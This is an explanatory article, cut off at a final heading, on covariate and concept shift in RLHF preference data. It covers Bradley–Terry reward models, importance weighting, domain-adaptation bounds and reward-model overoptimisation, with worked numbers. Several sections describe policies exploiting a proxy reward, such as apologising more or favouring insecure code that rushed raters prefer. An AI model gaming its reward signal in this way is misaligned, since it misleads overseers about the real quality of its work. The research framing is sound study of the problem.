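# Covariate Shift and Concept Shift in Human Preferences as AI Outputs Improve

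## What are covariate shift and concept shift when the labels are human preferences?

Covariate shift and concept shift are two ways old data can stop being a reliable guide to new cases. In a covariate shift, the cases change, but each case would still get the same label as before. In a concept shift, the same case gets a different label. For a spam filter, it would be a covariate shift if users started to receive more mail in Spanish, and a concept shift if they decided that newsletters they once enjoyed were now junk.

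The distinction matters for AI because developers train language models on human preferences. They show people pairs of answers and use each person's choice as a label. Collecting labels takes time and money, and the models improve in the meantime, so the available labels often concern answers from an earlier, weaker model. If only the answers have changed, statisticians have methods for learning about the new answers from the old labels. But if people now judge the same answer differently, or cannot judge the new answers well, those methods converge on the wrong result, and more data of the same kind will not help.

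### From a rater's choice to a training signal

The usual procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) set out the reasoning behind this kind of training in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. People can often recognise a good email or a well-run business, but nobody can write down a formula for either. Leike and colleagues therefore proposed learning what people want from their feedback and letting the machine work out how to achieve it. Their proposal assumes that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing it.

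*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) divides the procedure into three steps. Developers first fine-tune a language model to imitate example answers. They then sample two answers to each prompt, ask a rater to pick one, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict the picks. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model. Researchers call the language model in this step a policy, meaning a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. A penalty keeps the policy close to where it started, because the reward model was trained only on answers from the starting policy. If the policy moves too far, the score can keep rising while the actual quality of the answers stalls or falls, which researchers call overoptimisation.

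Raters often record how much better one answer is, as well as which one they prefer. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes five-point scales that run from "A is much better" to "B is much better", and an eight-point scale that rules out ties. Developers commonly reduce these ratings to a choice of A or B before training. Lambert also warns that the preferred answer may itself be wrong, just less wrong than the other.

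To get from choices to scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers, and e is about 2.718. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives 0.73, so about 73 raters in 100 would choose A. A score difference of 0 gives 50 in 100, and a difference of 3 gives 95. Scores of 12 and 11 would also give 73 because, as Lambert points out, adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the probabilities.

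During training, the developers know the raters' choices but not the scores, so they adjust the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the formula. For each pair, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the rater's choice. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the loss is 0.31 when the rater chose A and 1.31 when the rater chose B. Over many pairs, training brings the predicted shares as close to the observed shares as the reward model allows.

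A comparative judgment of which of two answers is better depends only on the difference between them, so it doesn't show whether either is good. An absolute judgment, such as a thumbs-up or a score out of five, does show this.

### Inputs, labels and the kinds of shift

Any collection of labelled examples has a joint distribution, and the joint distribution splits into two factors:

P(input, label) = P(input) × P(label | input)

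In preference data, the input is a prompt together with two answers, A and B, and the label is the rater's choice between them. P(input) is the distribution of inputs that raters see. P(label | input), where the bar means "given", is the share of a particular pool of raters, working under particular instructions, who would choose A or B for that input.

In 2000 the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira introduced the term covariate shift in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*. A covariate is an input variable, and the method in the title weights each old example by how much more likely it is under the new distribution than under the old. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) collected later definitions in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* and found that some contradicted each other, including one in which covariate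 shift occurs when P(label | input) changes. Their own definition follows the more common usage, in which P(input) differs between the old data and the new but P(label | input) stays the same.

In a hypothetical example, a company collects raters' choices between pairs of programming answers. With its old model, 70% of the pairs contain one program that runs and one that crashes, and raters choose the working program 95% of the time. In the other 30%, both programs run, and raters choose the one with fuller comments 60% of the time. The model then improves, and only 10% of pairs contain a crash. If the 95% and 60% rates stay the same, this is covariate shift without concept shift. The share of all choices that go to the program raters usually prefer still falls from 84.5% to 63.5%. A manager who saw only that total might conclude that the raters had become careless, even though their preferences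 had not changed.

Suppose instead that raters have grown tired of long comments and now choose the more heavily commented program only 35% of the time. This is a concept shift, and it can happen even if the pairs are exactly the ones the company used before. A reward model trained on the old choices will keep giving the higher score to the program that most raters now reject.

Researchers can also create a concept shift deliberately. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) describes an experiment in which a small model, instead of human raters, scores each text for anger and for fear. A mixing coefficient combines the two scores, and the Bradley–Terry model turns the combined scores into choices. The researchers labelled the training pairs with the coefficient at 0.1, then tested the resulting policies with coefficients from 0 to 1. Changing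 the coefficient can change which text in a pair is preferred, even though the texts stay the same. The experiment is a clean test of an algorithm, but it doesn't show whether real raters change in this way, or by how much.

In label shift, which Moreno-Torres and colleagues call prior probability shift, the proportions of the labels change but the distribution of inputs for each label stays the same. This definition splits the joint distribution the other way, into P(label) × P(input | label). Moreno-Torres and colleagues use "prior probability shift" only for problems where the label causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms, and "covariate shift" only for problems where the input determines the label, as a cardholder's behaviour determines whether there has been fraud.

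Ordinary preference data belong with the fraud case, since the rater reads the answers before choosing. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) makes this direction explicit by treating the prompt and the two answers as a treatment, in the medical sense, and the choice as its outcome. Label shift can arise only when developers fix the label before the text exists. In Lambert's example, a developer asks a model for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g, then asks for one without that rule, and marks the first as the preferred answer to the stricter request. If a team made equal numbers of compliant and non-compliant poems one month and four compliant poems for every non-compliant one the next, the share of "good" labels would rise from 50% to 80%, while each kind of poem would look the same as before.

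A rise in thumbs-up ratings after a model upgrade can look like label shift too. But Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015) note in *Characterizing Concept Drift* that P(label) cannot change unless P(input) or P(label | input) changes. The extra approval must therefore come from different inputs, a different way of judging them, or both, and we can't tell which from the total alone.

Webb and colleagues use the related term "concept drift" for any change in the joint distribution, as does *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), so both count a pure covariate shift as concept drift. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) notes that many researchers call a change in P(label | input) "real" drift and a change in P(input) "virtual" drift, and that some use "concept shift" for sudden changes and "concept drift" for slow ones. For preference data, the most useful definition of concept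 shift is any change in the probability of a label given the same input, whether fast or slow, and whether or not the inputs also change.

That last clause departs from Moreno-Torres and colleagues, who define concept shift, for problems where the input determines the label, as a change in P(label | input) while P(input) stays the same. They put shifts where both change in a separate category, and call these "so hard that we currently consider them impossible to solve". This is the case to worry about as AI models improve, because the answers are certain to change and the raters may change too. "Impossible" seems about right if developers have only the old labels, which don't record how people judge now, but it is too strong if they can pay for fresh labels on the new answers.

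### Why a better model changes the inputs

For preference data, the two factors can be written out in more detail. The probability of finding a particular record in the dataset, with prompt, winning answer A and losing answer B, is in essence

P(prompt) × π(A | prompt) × π(B | prompt) × P(A preferred to B | prompt)

where π is the policy that wrote the answers. The first three terms make up P(input). The last is P(label | input). Training alters π, and in this expression it alters nothing else. A better policy therefore produces a covariate shift by construction, provided that the last term stays fixed.

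Ackermann and colleagues use these products to calculate how much likelier a record is under the new policy than under the old. They divide the new policy's product by the old policy's. P(prompt) cancels because the prompts come from the same source, and the raters' choice probability cancels because it is the same in both products. A developer can compute the remaining ratio of output probabilities from the two policies, without consulting any raters.

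The second cancellation assumes that raters' preferences stay the same. Suppose raters chose A over B 73% of the time when the company collected the data, but would choose it 60% of the time today. Then a factor of 0.60/0.73 stays in the fraction, and it can't be detected from the policies' output probabilities. Some experiments ensure that the assumption holds by replacing the raters with a gold reward model, a large model that stands in for human judgement and stays fixed throughout the experiment.

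Leike and colleagues identified the problem of shifting inputs in 2018. They wanted reward models to stay accurate in situations the policy has never visited, classified this as a dataset shift problem, and thought it unclear what a principled solution would look like. In practice, developers commonly respond by continuing to collect preference data. Lambert reports that they work on the assumption that the best data come from the current family of models, and notes that Meta collected data in 14 stages for its language model Llama 2.

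Repeated collection also gives P(label | input) more chances to change. In Lambert's account, the buyer and the vendor of preference data first agree on detailed instructions for raters, including priorities and corner cases. The vendor then delivers the data in weekly batches over perhaps six weeks, with the early weeks spent partly on calibration. Each revision of the instructions is a deliberate change that may cause concept shift. Raters may also change how they judge without new instructions, for instance because they use better models at home and have come to expect more. The mathematics of covariate shift applies only if P(label | input) stays fixed, and whether it does is an empirical question.

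### What a recorded preference measures

So far "preference" has meant whatever the rater clicked. In everyday use, the word covers three things that can diverge as outputs improve. The verdict is the judgement the rater records. The informed judgement is the verdict the same rater would give with enough time, knowledge and evidence. The quality of the answer is how well it does what the task requires, such as whether the program runs or the diagnosis is right.

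Economists have long distinguished the first two. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Harsanyi separates a person's actual preferences, which show in choices and statements, from informed preferences, which the person would have with all the relevant information and full use of it. His example is Ron, who has pneumonia. Medicine A is the best treatment, but Ron believes that B is, and asks for B. His actual preference is for B and his informed preference is for A, though his goal in both cases is to get well. Harsanyi concedes that informed preferences are theoretical constructs that nobody can observe directly, and the same is true of a rater's informed judgement. The dataset contains the verdicts raters actually gave, though researchers can approximate informed judgement with more time, better evidence or expert help.

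Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How are Preferences Revealed?*, name five signs that this gap may be large in consumers' choices, and two of them apply easily to rating. One is complexity, which adds noise because people misjudge the value of options they do not fully understand. The other is limited personal experience, because people learn what is good for them largely from feedback. In surveys the paper cites, workers on average rated their own employer's shares as less risky than a diversified fund. A rater who picks between two long medical answers is in much the same position, and will probably never find out which answer was right.

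Some labels may also reflect no underlying preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on sixty years of survey research to argue that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion, or form one on the spot. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from preference data, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Removing raters also changes whose values the data contain, so the flips do not prove that the removed ratings reflected no real preference. Ghafouri and colleagues expect preferences to be stable where one answer is clearly better, but such pairs are likely to become rarer as models stop making obvious mistakes.

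Informed judgement and quality can also differ. A doctor who fully understands both answers may still prefer the shorter one, even though it is less complete. A poem probably has no quality beyond what informed readers would say, but a proof or a program clearly does. For these, a rater's full understanding is valuable mainly because raters who understand an answer tend to judge its quality correctly.

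The assumption behind reusing old labels can fail in two ways. First, raters may come to value something else. For example, they may start to prefer brief answers to thorough ones, or stop forgiving a small error. Their informed judgement has then changed and their verdicts change with it, so P(label | input) changes even for pairs they judged before, which is concept shift in the textbook sense.

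Or raters may no longer be able to tell which answer is better. Leike and colleagues list outputs that people struggle to evaluate directly, including machine code, a folded protein, and the introduction of a new gene into an ecosystem, whose effects appear late. A rater who can't compare two programs of a thousand lines each today might have been just as unable to compare them three years ago. In that case P(verdict | input) has not changed for any input, and formally there is only a covariate shift. But the raters' verdicts nearly matched the informed judgement on the old, easy pairs, and they don't on the new ones. A correction for covariate shift would then recover the verdicts accurately, when the target should be the informed judgement.

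Under the Bradley–Terry formula, giving raters too little time can shrink or even reverse the score difference that a reward model learns. Suppose 90% of raters would choose program A over program B if they had a day to test both, because B has a security hole. That is a score difference of 2.2 in A's favour. With ten minutes each, only 55% choose A, and the learned difference shrinks to 0.2. If B is also better presented and 60% of the raters with ten minutes choose it, the difference becomes −0.4, and training pushes the policy towards the program with the security hole.

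## What does correcting for covariate shift assume?

Suppose a company's old model wrote 80% routine answers and 20% ambitious ones. Raters judged each answer on its own and accepted 90% of the routine answers and 60% of the ambitious ones, or 84% overall. A new model writes 20% routine answers and 80% ambitious ones. The company wants to know what share of the new answers raters would accept, but no one has judged them yet.

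If raters still accept each kind of answer at the same rate, the company can estimate how often they will accept the new answers from the old labels alone. Routine answers are now a quarter as common as before, so each old label on a routine answer gets a weight of 0.25. Ambitious answers are four times as common, so each of their labels gets a weight of 4. Among 1,000 old labels, there are 720 accepted routine answers and 120 accepted ambitious ones. Weighting changes these counts to 180 and 480, which add up to 660 out of a total weight of 1,000. The company can therefore expect raters to accept 66% of the new answers.

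This method is importance weighting. It works for any quantity L that depends on an input x and its label y, such as a reward model's loss, or a score of 1 for "accept" and 0 for "reject". The three-line derivation follows *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Maia Polo and Vicente, 2020), except that it writes out the label probabilities. Σ is a sum over all inputs and labels.

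New average of L = Σ P_new(x) × P_new(y | x) × L(x, y)

= Σ P_old(x) × P_old(y | x) × [P_new(x) / P_old(x)] × [P_new(y | x) / P_old(y | x)] × L(x, y)

= old average of w(x) × L(x, y), where w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x)

The second line only multiplies and divides by the old probabilities. The third line drops the second bracket because the label probability cancels, which happens only if raters would give each input the same labels at the same rates as before.

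Now suppose that raters have become stricter and accept only 70% of routine answers and 50% of ambitious ones. The new model's true acceptance rate is 54%, but the weighted estimate is still 66% because it relies on the old labels. The missing bracket would have multiplied the 180 by 70/90 and the 480 by 50/60, giving 140 and 400, which add up to the correct 540. Adding more old labels only narrows the 95% confidence interval around the wrong estimate, from about 60–72% with 1,000 labels to 65.8–66.2% with a million.

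### Overlap and the cost of large weights

The derivation also divides by P_old(x), so every kind of input the new model produces must have had some chance of appearing in the old data. If 10% of the new answers are of a kind the old model never wrote, the company has no old labels to reweight for them. Raters might accept all of these answers or none, so the overall acceptance rate is uncertain by 10 percentage points, however many old labels the company has.

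Overlap can hold on paper and still be too thin to use. In the example, the 200 labels on ambitious answers carry 80% of the total weight, so the estimate depends mostly on a fifth of the data. The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights:

1,000² / (800 × 0.25² + 200 × 4²) = 1,000,000 / 3,250 ≈ 308

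The 1,000 old labels are worth about as much as 308 labels on the new answers would be. Maia Polo and Vicente express this as a share, here 0.308, and prove that as the data grow, the share settles at a value that depends only on how far apart the two input distributions are. Collecting more old labels therefore raises the number of new labels they are worth, but not the share. They also adapt an earlier bound on the gap between the weighted error and the true error. The bound is proportional to one over the square root of the share, so a share of 0.308 makes it 1.8 times as large as it would be with no shift.

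They also prove that describing the inputs with more features never raises the share, and often lowers it. Suppose short answers also fall from 80% to 20% with the new model, among routine and ambitious answers alike, and raters don't care about length. If the weights account for length anyway, they range from 1/16 to 16, and the effective sample size falls from 308 to 95. With six features that shift this way, the formula gives less than one effective label per thousand. Language models' answers differ in far more than six ways, many of which probably have no effect on raters.

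In *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this problem by compressing each input into a short list of features that predict the label. They then compute the weights from those features alone and use the weights to fit the final predictor. If the compression works and the functions involved have bounded slope, their upper bound on the extra error shrinks roughly as n^(−1/(2+d)), where n is the number of examples and d is the number of features. Halving the bound therefore takes 128 times as much data with 5 features, and an infeasible 2¹⁰² times as much with 100. On six synthetic and real datasets, the full method had the highest average accuracy of the four variants they compared.

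The compression has to keep everything the label depends on. Otherwise it can create a concept shift where there was none. Suppose raters accept ambitious programs that run and reject those that crash, and the only recorded feature is "ambitious". If more of the new model's ambitious programs run, raters will accept ambitious programs more often, even though they would judge each program as before. The company example makes the same assumption, since its weights treat all ambitious answers alike.

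In most applications, the weights also have to be estimated, because the two input distributions are unknown. A common method is to train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If it is trained on equal numbers of each and gives an input an 80% chance of being new, that input's weight is 0.8/0.2, or 4. Developers of language models can skip this step if they kept the old policy, since they can compute the weights from the two policies' output probabilities. *TILT* (2026) uses no weights. It fits the sum of two functions to the old labels, penalises the second function for being large on unlabelled new inputs, and then uses only the first. The second function can absorb the first one's mistakes on old inputs, but the penalty limits this where the new inputs lie. The method still assumes that a given input has the same label probabilities in the old data and the new.

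Even exact weights are usually not the best ones. *Optimizing importance weighting in the presence of sub-population shifts* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2024) shows that they remove the bias but increase the variance, because the fitted model depends heavily on a few examples. The paper derives the best compromise for a linear regression with two groups whose averages differ. Suppose the second group makes up 20% of the old data and 80% of the new, the groups' averages differ by one standard deviation of the noise, and there are 99 features. With 1,000 examples, the best weights under the paper's formula are those that would be exact if the second group made up 57% of the new data, instead of the true 80%. With 100,000 examples, the figure is 79.6%. A company with few old labels will therefore usually do better to correct only part of the way, even when it knows the shift exactly.

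### When weighting changes what a model learns

Weights always matter for estimating an average such as the acceptance rate, but they matter less for training a model that predicts the label from the input. If some setting of the model's parameters gives the true label probabilities, ordinary training on enough of the old inputs will find it without weights. *Lecture 3* (Tian, 2024) gives a short proof. For any single input, the expected log loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. The true parameters are therefore best for every input, so changing how often each input appears cannot make another setting better.

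Weighting can improve predictions on the new inputs when the model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters can represent the truth. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) uses the example of fitting a straight line to a quadratic curve. Suppose the truth is y = x², and the old inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 apart from a few larger ones. The best line for the bulk of the data is about y = x − 1/6, which predicts 1.8 at x = 2, where the true value is 4. If the new inputs lie between 1 and 2, the best line is about y = 3x − 13/6, which predicts 3.8 at the same point. Weighting moves the fit from the first line towards the second. Fitting a quadratic would give y = x² with or without weighting. Shimodaira's 2000 paper showed that, for a misspecified model, the best weight is the ratio of new to old input densities when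 the sample is large enough.

Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, extend the first half of this result to finite samples. They prove that when the model can represent the truth, no algorithm beats ordinary unweighted training by more than a constant factor in the worst case. Unlike many results on weighting, theirs does not require a bounded density ratio. The error still depends on the shift, and it grows when predictions for new inputs rely on parameters that are hard to estimate from the old data. For misspecified models, they prove that weighted training is optimal in certain cases.

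The Bradley–Terry formula restricts which preferences a reward model can represent, and a larger network cannot remove that restriction. Ge and colleagues argue that modern models are so large that they come close to representing any truth, but this may be true only of the network inside a reward model. Suppose 73% of raters prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C. The score differences are each about 1, so the formula requires 88% to prefer A to C. If only 60% do, which can easily happen when raters care about different things, no set of scores fits all three comparisons. How the comparisons are weighted then affects which ones the reward model gets right.

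### Why deep networks can ignore the weights

Weights affect training by changing which mistakes count most, but a large neural network may fit every training label and have no mistakes to trade off. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2018) tested whether weights still matter for such networks. It trained networks to tell cats from dogs in 10,000 small photographs, weighting one class more heavily than the other at ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights clearly affected how many test images the networks called dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the effect had largely vanished. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test image, while networks with the same weighting but different random starting points agreed only 78% of the time. The 82% is somewhat inflated because each of the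 17 models was a majority vote of nine networks.

Flipping 5% of the training labels at random did not restore the effect of the weights, since the network could fit the wrong labels too. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not restore it either. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers, restored some of it in one type of network. A penalty on large parameters (L2 regularisation) also restored some of it, but Byrd and Lipton found this unsatisfactory because the effect of a weight then depends on the strength of a penalty that has nothing to do with the shift. Removing examples from one class had a lasting effect, so developers with plenty of data could discard some of the over-represented examples instead of giving them less weight.

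*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) explained the result mathematically. When a linear model can separate the two classes perfectly, training with the usual losses moves its boundary towards the one farthest from the nearest examples on each side. Giving an example a weight of 4 is like including it four times, and extra copies in the same place do not move that boundary, although the weights change how fast training reaches it. If the model cannot separate the classes, the weights also change the final result. Preference data cannot be separated when two raters make opposite choices on the same pair, because no reward model can agree with both. If each pair has only one label, a large enough reward model may fit them all.

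The choice of loss also matters. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, traced the problem to losses that fall off exponentially once an example is on the correct side of the boundary. With a loss that falls off more slowly, as a power of the distance from the boundary, the weights kept their effect even in networks that fitted every label. The new loss beat the weighted standard loss by up to 9% in test accuracy. In the case they analysed mathematically, cubing the usual weights gave good results. The standard loss for reward models also falls off exponentially.

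*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) concluded that a broad family of reweighting methods, including ones that keep updating the weights during training, end up close to ordinary unweighted training when the model is large enough. Adding a penalty does not help if it is too small to affect training accuracy much. This is compatible with Byrd and Lipton's result if the penalty has to be strong enough to stop the network from fitting every label. Another option is to keep most of the network fixed and retrain only its last layer with weighted examples. Holstege and colleagues did this on image and text benchmarks, and optimising the weights generally improved accuracy on average and for the worst-served group.

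The problem is probably milder for reward models than the cat and dog experiment suggests, because developers usually train them for at most a few passes through the data. When Byrd and Lipton trained the language model BERT to recognise paraphrases, the most heavily weighted versions took over 100 passes to settle, compared with the usual three or four. A weighted reward model would therefore still partly reflect its weights, but how much would depend on when training stopped.

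### A bound on the error for new inputs

Importance weighting assumes that the label probabilities are unchanged. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, did not make this assumption. They asked how badly a rule learned from old data could do on new data if both the inputs and the labels may have changed. Leaving out a term for sampling error, their answer for any rule h in a chosen class of rules is:

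new error of h ≤ old error of h + d/2 + λ

The divergence d measures how much the inputs have changed, relative to this class of rules. Any two rules in the class disagree at some rate on the old inputs and at some rate on the new ones, and d is twice the largest gap between these two rates over all pairs of rules. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of errors on the old and new data that any single rule in the class can achieve.

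The proof compares h with this best joint rule. The new error of h is at most the new error of the joint rule plus the rate at which the two rules disagree on new inputs. That rate exceeds their rate of disagreement on old inputs by at most d/2, and their rate of disagreement on old inputs is at most the sum of their old errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

In the company's case, four rules can predict "accept" or "reject" from whether an answer is routine or ambitious. The rule "accept everything" has an old error of 0.16. The largest gap comes from two rules that differ only on ambitious answers, which make up 20% of the old answers and 80% of the new, so d/2 is 0.60. If the raters haven't changed, "accept everything" is also the best joint rule, with errors of 0.16 and 0.34, so λ is 0.50. The bound is then 1.26, which is useless as a guarantee because no error rate can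 exceed 1. Concept shift enters the bound through λ. If acceptance falls to 70% for routine answers and 50% for ambitious ones, λ rises from 0.50 to 0.62, while the old error and the divergence stay the same. The true error of "accept everything" also rises by 12 points, from 0.34 to 0.46.

A developer can estimate the first two terms using only old labels and unlabelled new answers. For instance, training a classifier to separate old inputs from new ones gives an estimate of the divergence. But λ includes an error on the new data, which the developer can't measure without new labels. A large λ also doesn't prove that a concept shift has occurred. In the example, λ was 0.50 before anything changed, because raters disagree and no rule can match all their verdicts.

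A simpler bound in the same work has a separate term for the average change in label probabilities, computed over either the old inputs or the new ones, whichever average is smaller. For the company, this term is 0.12. Ben-David and colleagues expected the change in labels to be small in practice, so they concentrated on the inputs. That was reasonable for examples like tagging parts of speech, since a word that is a noun in a news story is usually also a noun in an email. There is less reason to expect people's standards for AI answers to change so little.

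### What no algorithm can guarantee

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that, in general, no algorithm can avoid the problem by making better use of the unlabelled new answers. The paper considers algorithms that receive labelled old examples and unlabelled new ones, and three assumptions that might help them: the label probabilities are unchanged, the divergence is small, and λ is small. Earlier work had shown that ordinary training succeeds when the divergence and λ are both small. The paper shows that unchanged label probabilities and only one of these two conditions are not enough. In either case, for any algorithm and any amount of data, the new inputs can be labelled so that the algorithm has at least a 50% chance of being wrong at least half the time, which is about as bad as tossing a coin for each label.

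The proof uses two sets of points that interleave along a line, like odd and even numbers. The old inputs are all odd and the new ones all even. Because the sets interleave, simple rules can hardly separate them, so the divergence is small. But no input appears in both sets, so assuming that each input keeps its old label probability doesn't constrain the labels of the even points. They could all have the label 1 or all have the label 0, and the algorithm would get the same data either way. Whatever it predicts, its error rates in the two cases add up to 1.

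In preference data, two policies almost never write the same pair of long answers. The old labels and the new answers alone can therefore never show that the covariate shift assumption is false, so testing it requires new preference labels.

Ben-David and colleagues also show that reweighting can make things worse. In one of their constructions, the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the rules predict 1 below some cutoff and 0 above it. For example, suppose the old inputs are spread evenly and are labeled 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and 1 everywhere else. The best cutoff is 0.7, which gets only the inputs above 0.9 wrong. Now suppose all the new inputs are above 0.9. Reweighting puts all the weight on the old examples there, which are labeled 1, so the cutoff moves up to 1. If the labels are unchanged, this reduces the error on new inputs from 100% to zero. If the new inputs are labeled 0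 instead, it raises the error from zero to 100%. The learner has the same data in both cases. Importance weighting gives the most weight to the old labels on outputs most like the new ones, so it does the most harm when raters would now reverse those labels.

These are worst cases, and real raters don't alternate between accepting and rejecting as answers change slightly. We can reasonably assume that similar answers get similar verdicts, which rules out the odd and even construction when the old and new answers are close together. This assumption helps less when the new answers are much better than any of the old ones. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner found that even under very strong assumptions about how the old and new data are related, the total number of examples an algorithm needs can increase without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. But they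 found that in some settings most of those examples can be unlabelled new inputs, while the number of old labels stays modest. That suits language models, since a developer can generate as many new answers as it likes for little more than the cost of running the model.

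## How far does covariate shift explain why reward models fail on better outputs?

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. In this example of overoptimisation, a policy can raise its score by apologising more, whether or not its answers improve.

Covariate shift is an obvious possible cause. If few of the old policy's answers contained apologies, the reward model's mistake in scoring them would hardly show in the training data, and it would become serious only as the policy apologised more. With human raters, the failure could also arise because their standards changed after they gave the labels, or because they misjudged the answers at the time. Researchers can rule out both by replacing the raters with a gold reward model, whose fixed scores define quality in the experiment.

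### Overoptimisation with a fixed judge

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) introduced this design in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They used 90,000 of these labels to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the proxies and scored the policies' answers with the gold model.

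They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, the policy itself changes. With both, the gold score rose at first and then fell, even as the proxy score continued to climb. To measure how far the policy had moved, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over the new policy's answers, of the logarithm of how much likelier each answer is under the new policy than under the old. With d as the square root of this divergence, the gain in gold score from reinforcement learning closely followed the formula:

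gold score = d × (α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. If α is 1 and β is 0.4, for example, the gold score peaks at 1.8 when d is about 4.5 and falls back to zero when d is about 12. For best-of-n sampling, d replaces log d in the formula. Gao and colleagues chose this version using values of n up to 1,000, then tested it successfully with values up to 60,000.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so overoptimisation lowered the gold score less. More labels helped too, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A policy five times as large reached its peak gold score at almost the same distance. Like early stopping, a KL penalty limited how far the policy moved but did not improve the gold score at a given distance. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings, but the survey *Reward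 Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) also concludes that the penalty alone cannot fully prevent overoptimisation.

Random error in the proxy explains part of the gap between the two scores, but probably not the fall in the gold score. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Selecting answers whose proxy score is 2 points above average then raises the gold score by only 1 point on average, because half of the proxy's gain is noise. But stronger selection still raises the gold score. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to the proxy's failures outside its training distribution. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a proxy may score longer answers higher at any length, and the policy will keep adding words after they have stopped helping. Gao and colleagues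 call the effect of noise "regressional Goodhart" and the failure outside the training data "extremal Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Noise with a different distribution could also make the gold score fall, so their explanation is plausible but not proven.

Overoptimisation can occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fitted the results of methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score.

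Pikus, LeVine and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, measured a reward model's accuracy under shift without training a policy. They inserted, deleted and replaced random words in posts and their summaries. Accuracy fell as they changed more words, and fell further when they corrupted the summaries than when they corrupted the posts. With light corruption, the reward model's confidence fell more slowly than its accuracy, so it was overconfident just outside its training data. But random words make answers worse, so the experiment didn't test the shift toward better answers that matters here. People had also labeled the intact summaries, so some labels may have been wrong for the corrupted ones.

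### How optimisation magnifies small errors

Optimising a policy against a reward model shifts it towards answers that the reward model overrates. With a KL penalty of strength τ, the best policy according to the reward model gives each answer its old probability multiplied by e^(score/τ), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) calls this exponential tilting and relates it to importance weighting. If the reward model scores an answer 0.1 too high and τ is 0.05, the error alone makes that answer e², or about 7.4, times as common as it should be, relative to a correctly scored one.

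Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, give a bound on the damage. For rewards between 0 and 1:

error in the new policy's average reward ≤ C × √(mean squared error on the training distribution)

C is the square root of the average squared importance weight, so it grows as the policy moves away from the training data. The proof expresses the average error on the new answers as a weighted average of the errors on the old ones, then applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, under which the average of a product is at most the product of the two factors' root mean squares.

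For the company in the previous section, C is again 1.8, so a root-mean-square error of 0.05 on the old answers could become an error of up to 0.09 in the new average. The bound soon becomes useless with stronger optimisation. For best-of-n sampling, C is about √(n/2), or 22 when n is 1,000, so the same error of 0.05 gives a bound of 1.1, although no error can exceed 1. The error in the average reaches the bound only if the error on each answer is proportional to its weight, but exponential tilting pushes towards this worst case by giving more weight to overrated answers.

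Tang and colleagues also show that C is at most the product of two factors, one for the change in prompts and one for the change in the policy, so developers can examine the two sources of shift separately. Collecting labels on answers similar to the current policy's lowers C, while collecting more relevant labels can lower the error on the training distribution. Tang and colleagues give no formula for dividing a labeling budget between these aims.

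The bound also assumes that the target reward stays fixed. If a reward model matched the raters' old preferences perfectly, the bound would be zero, however far the policy moved. But if raters now scored the new answers 0.2 lower on average than they would have under their old preferences, the reward model would score those answers too high by an average of 0.2.

### Correcting the reward model with old labels

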